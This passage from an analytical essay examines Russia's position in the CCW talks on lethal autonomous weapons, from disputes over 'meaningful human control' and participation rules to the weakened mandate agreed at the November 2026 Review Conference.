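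The December text was not very strict either. It described human judgement and control as "needed", but introduced the specific measures with "should". Other states also resisted a firm duty. In the September debate, Türkiye argued that human control over the use of force is not an established rule of customary law, because such a rule requires both consistent state practice and a sense of legal obligation. The American delegate agreed that control and human judgement have no status in customary law, and would not accept them as a legal standard.

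### The quarrel over "meaningful human control"

Many supporters of a treaty call the standard they want "meaningful human control". In 2018 Russia doubted that anyone could develop criteria for a due level of "significance" in human control over a machine. Since 2021 it has explicitly rejected "meaningful human control", saying the concept has no general relation to law and politicises the discussion.

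Russia is right that IHL treaties do not contain the term "meaningful human control", but states write treaties partly to agree on terms that the law lacks. Russia's complaint that the term is vague would also apply to existing IHL, which relies on words such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions. Armies have learned to work with those words. Russia's own 2018 paper recommends "a due level of human control", which is no easier to measure.

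Changing the wording has not removed Russia's objection. The December text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Russia had already rejected a nearly identical phrase as irrelevant to law in a 2025 submission on military AI, along with the concepts of predictability and reliability. Yet in 2021 it had expected limits to increase predictability, and the 2025 submission repeats its list of means of control, which starts with greater reliability. Russia evidently accepts these ideas as guidance for its own forces but objects when other states try to make them a common standard.

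### What discretion leaves open

Russia's own doctrine is an example of national discretion in practice. In 2022 Russia adopted a concept for how its armed forces develop and use weapons with AI, which it presented to the GGE in 2023. According to *Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023), the defence ministry's guiding approach to research and development was to keep a human in the loop, which usually means that a person takes part in each decision to strike. That would be stricter than anything on the 2024 list.

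But a state can tighten or drop a national approach by itself, and other governments would have no agreed rule beyond IHL to hold Russia to. The approach may also come under pressure as Russia buys more of these weapons. The Kremlin plans to use AI widely in its armaments programme for 2027 to 2036, according to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*.

If each state decides for itself how to keep human control, there is no common minimum, as Austria warned. One army may let the munition search for ten minutes over an enemy-held training ground with no civilians, while another lets it search all day along a road that refugees use. Both can say that they have kept human control. The second may well be violating the duty to take precautions, but states have not agreed how much control that duty requires.

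Russia argues that states differ in their needs and means, and that the law prescribes no particular form of control. In 2018 it wrote that states should rely on their own standards. In June 2026 it praised a flexible approach that takes account of "national specifics" and technological capabilities, though it was discussing legal reviews of weapons. Russia is right that military needs differ, since a system that guards a dam needs different limits from one that hunts vehicles behind enemy lines. In 2019 it listed both the protection of nuclear power plants and dams and the destruction of military facilities among the possible uses of LAWS. Türkiye added in September 2026 that systems must be able to defend themselves, navigate and complete their missions when an enemy jams their communications.

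These differences justify different settings, but they do not rule out a shared minimum. Stop Killer Robots told the GGE that the level of control should always be the same, namely sufficient, but that the measures for achieving it may vary. A treaty could oblige every state to limit targets, area and duration before each use but leave the actual figures to its commanders, so the crew at the dam would choose different limits from the crew over the farmland.

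Russia would struggle to oppose such a rule on the grounds it has given so far. It has accepted that these limits can help armies comply with the law. In its June 2026 paper, it also said that states need a "unified and clear understanding" of how the law works in practice to fulfil their obligations. For the munition over the farmland, that understanding would have to include how long and where it may search before the crew has to look again.

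## How has Russia kept the talks in the CCW and resisted treaty language?

Russia accepts only the CCW as the forum for adopting a shared minimum of that kind, and the CCW can adopt nothing if Russia objects. Since 2022, Russia has also fought over who may take part in CCW meetings, and in 2026 it helped to weaken two texts that might have led to a treaty.

### The case for the CCW

Russia argues that the CCW balances humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, includes the main military powers and decides by consensus. It calls moving the subject to another forum "counterproductive".

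Membership is the best of these reasons, because China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States all belong to the CCW. When other governments lost patience with it in the past, they wrote separate treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. None of those five countries joined either treaty, and Russia has since used both types of weapon in Ukraine. The five could also stay out of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons.

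All five countries also sit in the UN General Assembly, so membership alone does not explain why the talks have to stay in Geneva. The important difference is that the Assembly can vote, so Russia could not stop other governments from writing a treaty there, though it would not have to join. After the CCW's 2023 meeting, Reaching Critical Will objected that governments intent on developing these weapons can use the forum to delay action endlessly.

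Russia could reply that its consent to a text means more because it could have refused. For example, Russia cannot dismiss the GGE's 2026 report as the work of an unfriendly majority. This is a good argument for seeking consensus, but a weaker one for making every other government wait for it.

### Votes in New York

Russia voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The first passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Russia responded to that request with its 2024 submission. The second passed by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and set up informal consultations in New York open to countries outside the CCW. The third passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and urged the CCW parties to complete their work on the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations.

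Fewer governments support a treaty than voted for these resolutions. The United States voted for the first two while opposing binding rules, and did not join Russia in voting against one until 2025. The votes do show that very few governments shared Russia's objection to the Assembly taking up the subject at all.

In *Great power identity in Russia's position on autonomous weapons systems* (2022), Anna Nadibaidze explains Russia's stance through its view of itself as a great power. She studied Russian statements to the CCW from 2014 to 2022 and found that two aims guided them, promoting a multipolar world and gaining recognition as an equal participant in world affairs. A forum that runs on consensus serves both aims because a Russian refusal counts as much there as an American one.

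Her explanation accounts for Russia's choice of forum better than for its opposition to new rules. The United States and Israel also oppose binding rules, and a military interest in keeping these weapons could explain all three countries' opposition. That interest explains less well why Russia has put so much effort into disputes over participation.

### Who may be in the room

In March 2022, soon after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia resisted the opening of a GGE session. According to Stop Killer Robots, Russia complained of discriminatory barriers to its full participation and then repeatedly blocked basic procedural decisions. After two days of deadlock, the Chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, moved the session into an informal format, which ended recording and live streaming. Stop Killer Robots asked for the stream to continue and the Chair agreed, but Russia blocked the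 request.

Russia later objected to observers' participation in the annual meeting of November 2023, and the parties held the whole meeting informally and negotiated its outcome behind closed doors. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* calls this unprecedented. Russia objected again a year later, and that meeting was also informal. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted what observers could do. In 2025 the parties agreed on a shortened format without a general debate, and the meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

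On the first day of the November 2026 Review Conference, Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda in a recurring dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Farge's Reuters report, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), adds that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings.

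In 2022 Russia complained about its own access, and from 2023 it sought to limit the access of others. The two positions are hard to justify by a single principle about participation, but both reflect a view of the CCW as a forum where governments deal with one another as equals and campaigners have no standing.

When a whole meeting becomes informal, outsiders cannot see which delegation objected to what, and Russia does not have to defend its objections in public. The evidence about Russia's role in the decisive hours of 2026 therefore comes mostly from unnamed diplomats and from people who support a treaty. Governments may have good reasons to bargain in private. In September 2026 the GGE's Chair himself sent the most disputed paragraphs to an informal session, which he thought a better setting for them, but closing one session to get a deal still leaves the rest of the week on the record.

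### From the rolling text to the September report

Reaching Critical Will lists drafts of the GGE's rolling text from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, and revisions to the section on characterising LAWS from September 2025. The Chair circulated another full draft in December 2025 for the one-week session in March 2026. During that session, according to WILPF, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text rose from over 40 to over 70, partly because a group of African states joined. By August, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), 66 of these states were CCW parties, just over half of the membership.

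Russia and other military powers had already shaped the text. SIPRI reports that Russia, China, Israel and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the characterisation of these weapons, although most states wanted to delete it. In September 2026 Belgium's delegate told the group that accepting the word had been a major concession, according to a United Nations transcript. He feared that further emphasis on lethal force would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons.

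The Chair circulated a draft of the final report on 7 July and a revised one on the morning of 3 September, a day and a half before the session was due to end. According to the unofficial, automatic United Nations transcript of that day, he said he had removed the former paragraph 34 because some delegations could not accept the word "shall", which to them implied treaty language. He did not want to replace it with "should" because that might weaken existing obligations. He suggested that the paragraph could return in future negotiations on an instrument.

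Austria said the deleted paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. IHL mainly restricts how armies use weapons, so a duty about making them would have gone further. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted the deletion. The Chair did not name the delegations that had objected, so the record does not establish that Russia was one of them, although the objection matches its position.

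He had softened other passages as well. One had required states to ensure that something was understood, and now required them only to ensure that it could be understood. He reworded several paragraphs to allow for differences between states' legal obligations, and shortened another so that it would not interfere in their internal matters. Switzerland's delegate called the result a minimum basis for moving forward and warned that more deletions could make the whole package fail.

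Russia's public response was friendly. Its delegate called the draft "another step in the right direction" and said Russia was interested in giving the Review Conference a practical, substantive document. He also said that several points needed "fine-tuning" and that Russia had not yet had time to study the new wording. The American delegate was more specific. He thought the draft dealt well with prohibitions and regulation and was a sufficient basis for further talks, but he wanted every statement of law to be accurate and anything that was not law to be clearly identified as non-legal.

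Much of the rest happened in private. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, cites two diplomatic sources who said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Russia's mission did not comment. Three weeks later The Washington Post gave a fuller account, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. As NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises it, American and Russian diplomats worked on the document for about 15 hours in a closed session and removed three kinds of safeguard:

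- requirements that the systems function in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- a clause obliging users to take ethical considerations into account
- a provision that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike

The recorded sessions support part of this account. On 3 September Armenia's delegate welcomed the draft's retention of safeguards on reliability, so some wording of that kind was still there at midday on Thursday. According to Reaching Critical Will, some participants had complained before the March session that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing from the Chair's text, so delegates may have lost some of this wording twice.

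Russia's papers make its reported role more believable. Russia had already dismissed predictability and reliability as irrelevant to law, and a duty to check each target would have contradicted its view that human control need not be direct.

Russia's share of the cutting is harder to establish. The Post's sources attributed the deletions to both delegations and said each had brought about ten lawyers. Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that the United States had also campaigned outside the meetings, formally approaching at least six countries about the draft, and a third said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. India and Türkiye also preferred guidelines to a treaty, so Russia could let others make part of its case.

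Compared with the December draft, the adopted report contained losses but also some gains for supporters of a treaty. It added the exception for targets that a crew has itself identified. But hours before the adoption, the text still referred throughout to human judgement and control, and it used "must" in at least six paragraphs, including the one on legal reviews. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate listed those paragraphs and put on record that "must" only reflected duties each state already had. He added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

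The report could keep the word "must" but not "shall" because delegations could read "must" as a description of existing law. Opponents of a treaty accepted a report that restated obligations as long as it created no new ones. Russia joined the consensus on those terms.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Russia restated its position a month before the conference, when Oleg Postnikov, head of the foreign ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, told the Interfax news agency that Moscow did not support "radically minded states" that wanted an immediate ban. He said that international law was fully applicable and already contained a wide range of restrictions that make warfare more humane. Most governments were not demanding an immediate ban. The leading proposal was to begin negotiations, and it would have regulated many of these weapons rather than banned them.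 Russia had not published its official position when the conference opened, according to *Reuters* (2026), a summary of Reuters reporting in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

The proposal called for the parties to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, an organisation that supports a treaty, reports that a clear majority backed the proposal early in the week. According to Farge, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time. A smaller group, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, wanted a protocol within a year. Kommersant reported after the conference that Russia, the United States, Israel and several other countries considered these demands premature and excessive.

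Delegates then weakened the proposal in closed meetings. The table follows Løvold's account of the drafts.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
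| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Thursday's draft also heavily qualified the purpose of the new text, which would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". The draft mandate thus included the claim that existing law is enough. A protocol that codified existing law would have been compatible with that claim because it would have added few duties or none, but the conference did not agree even to this limited mandate.

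By 2:00 on Saturday the text no longer committed states to a treaty, since it referred to an "instrument", which can be non-binding. Russia still reportedly refused both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its objection to the second phrase is hard to explain by its argument that existing law is enough, because the convention's full title includes "Prohibitions or Restrictions" on certain weapons, and Russia itself says that IHL restricts the use of LAWS. Perhaps it feared that the phrase would settle the content of the instrument in advance.

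Delegates said informally that Russia's head of delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations. The claim may have been true or a bargaining tactic, but either way it spared Russia from having to explain why this particular text went too far.

The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julian Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to "negotiate" but had settled on "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He did not name the countries. The claim that Russia was the last holdout comes mainly from Løvold's reporting, though Farge also writes that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. Løvold says that the United States had also been weakening the text earlier in the week, but he attributes the last two refusals to Russia alone.

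The final mandate gives the parties about two years to produce an instrument. It is a little stronger than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of one. Thöni told AFP that the work should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which lawful weapons states can regulate. Supporters of a treaty have wanted these two tiers for years, although the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were removed.

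Russia and the United States did not get quite what they had sought, although Løvold concludes that they did. Russia had asked in September for the GGE to remain a forum for discussion, and the United States had proposed five years of talks on a text that would definitely be non-binding. They did keep open whether the instrument will be binding, and each can still block it. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Farge that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".
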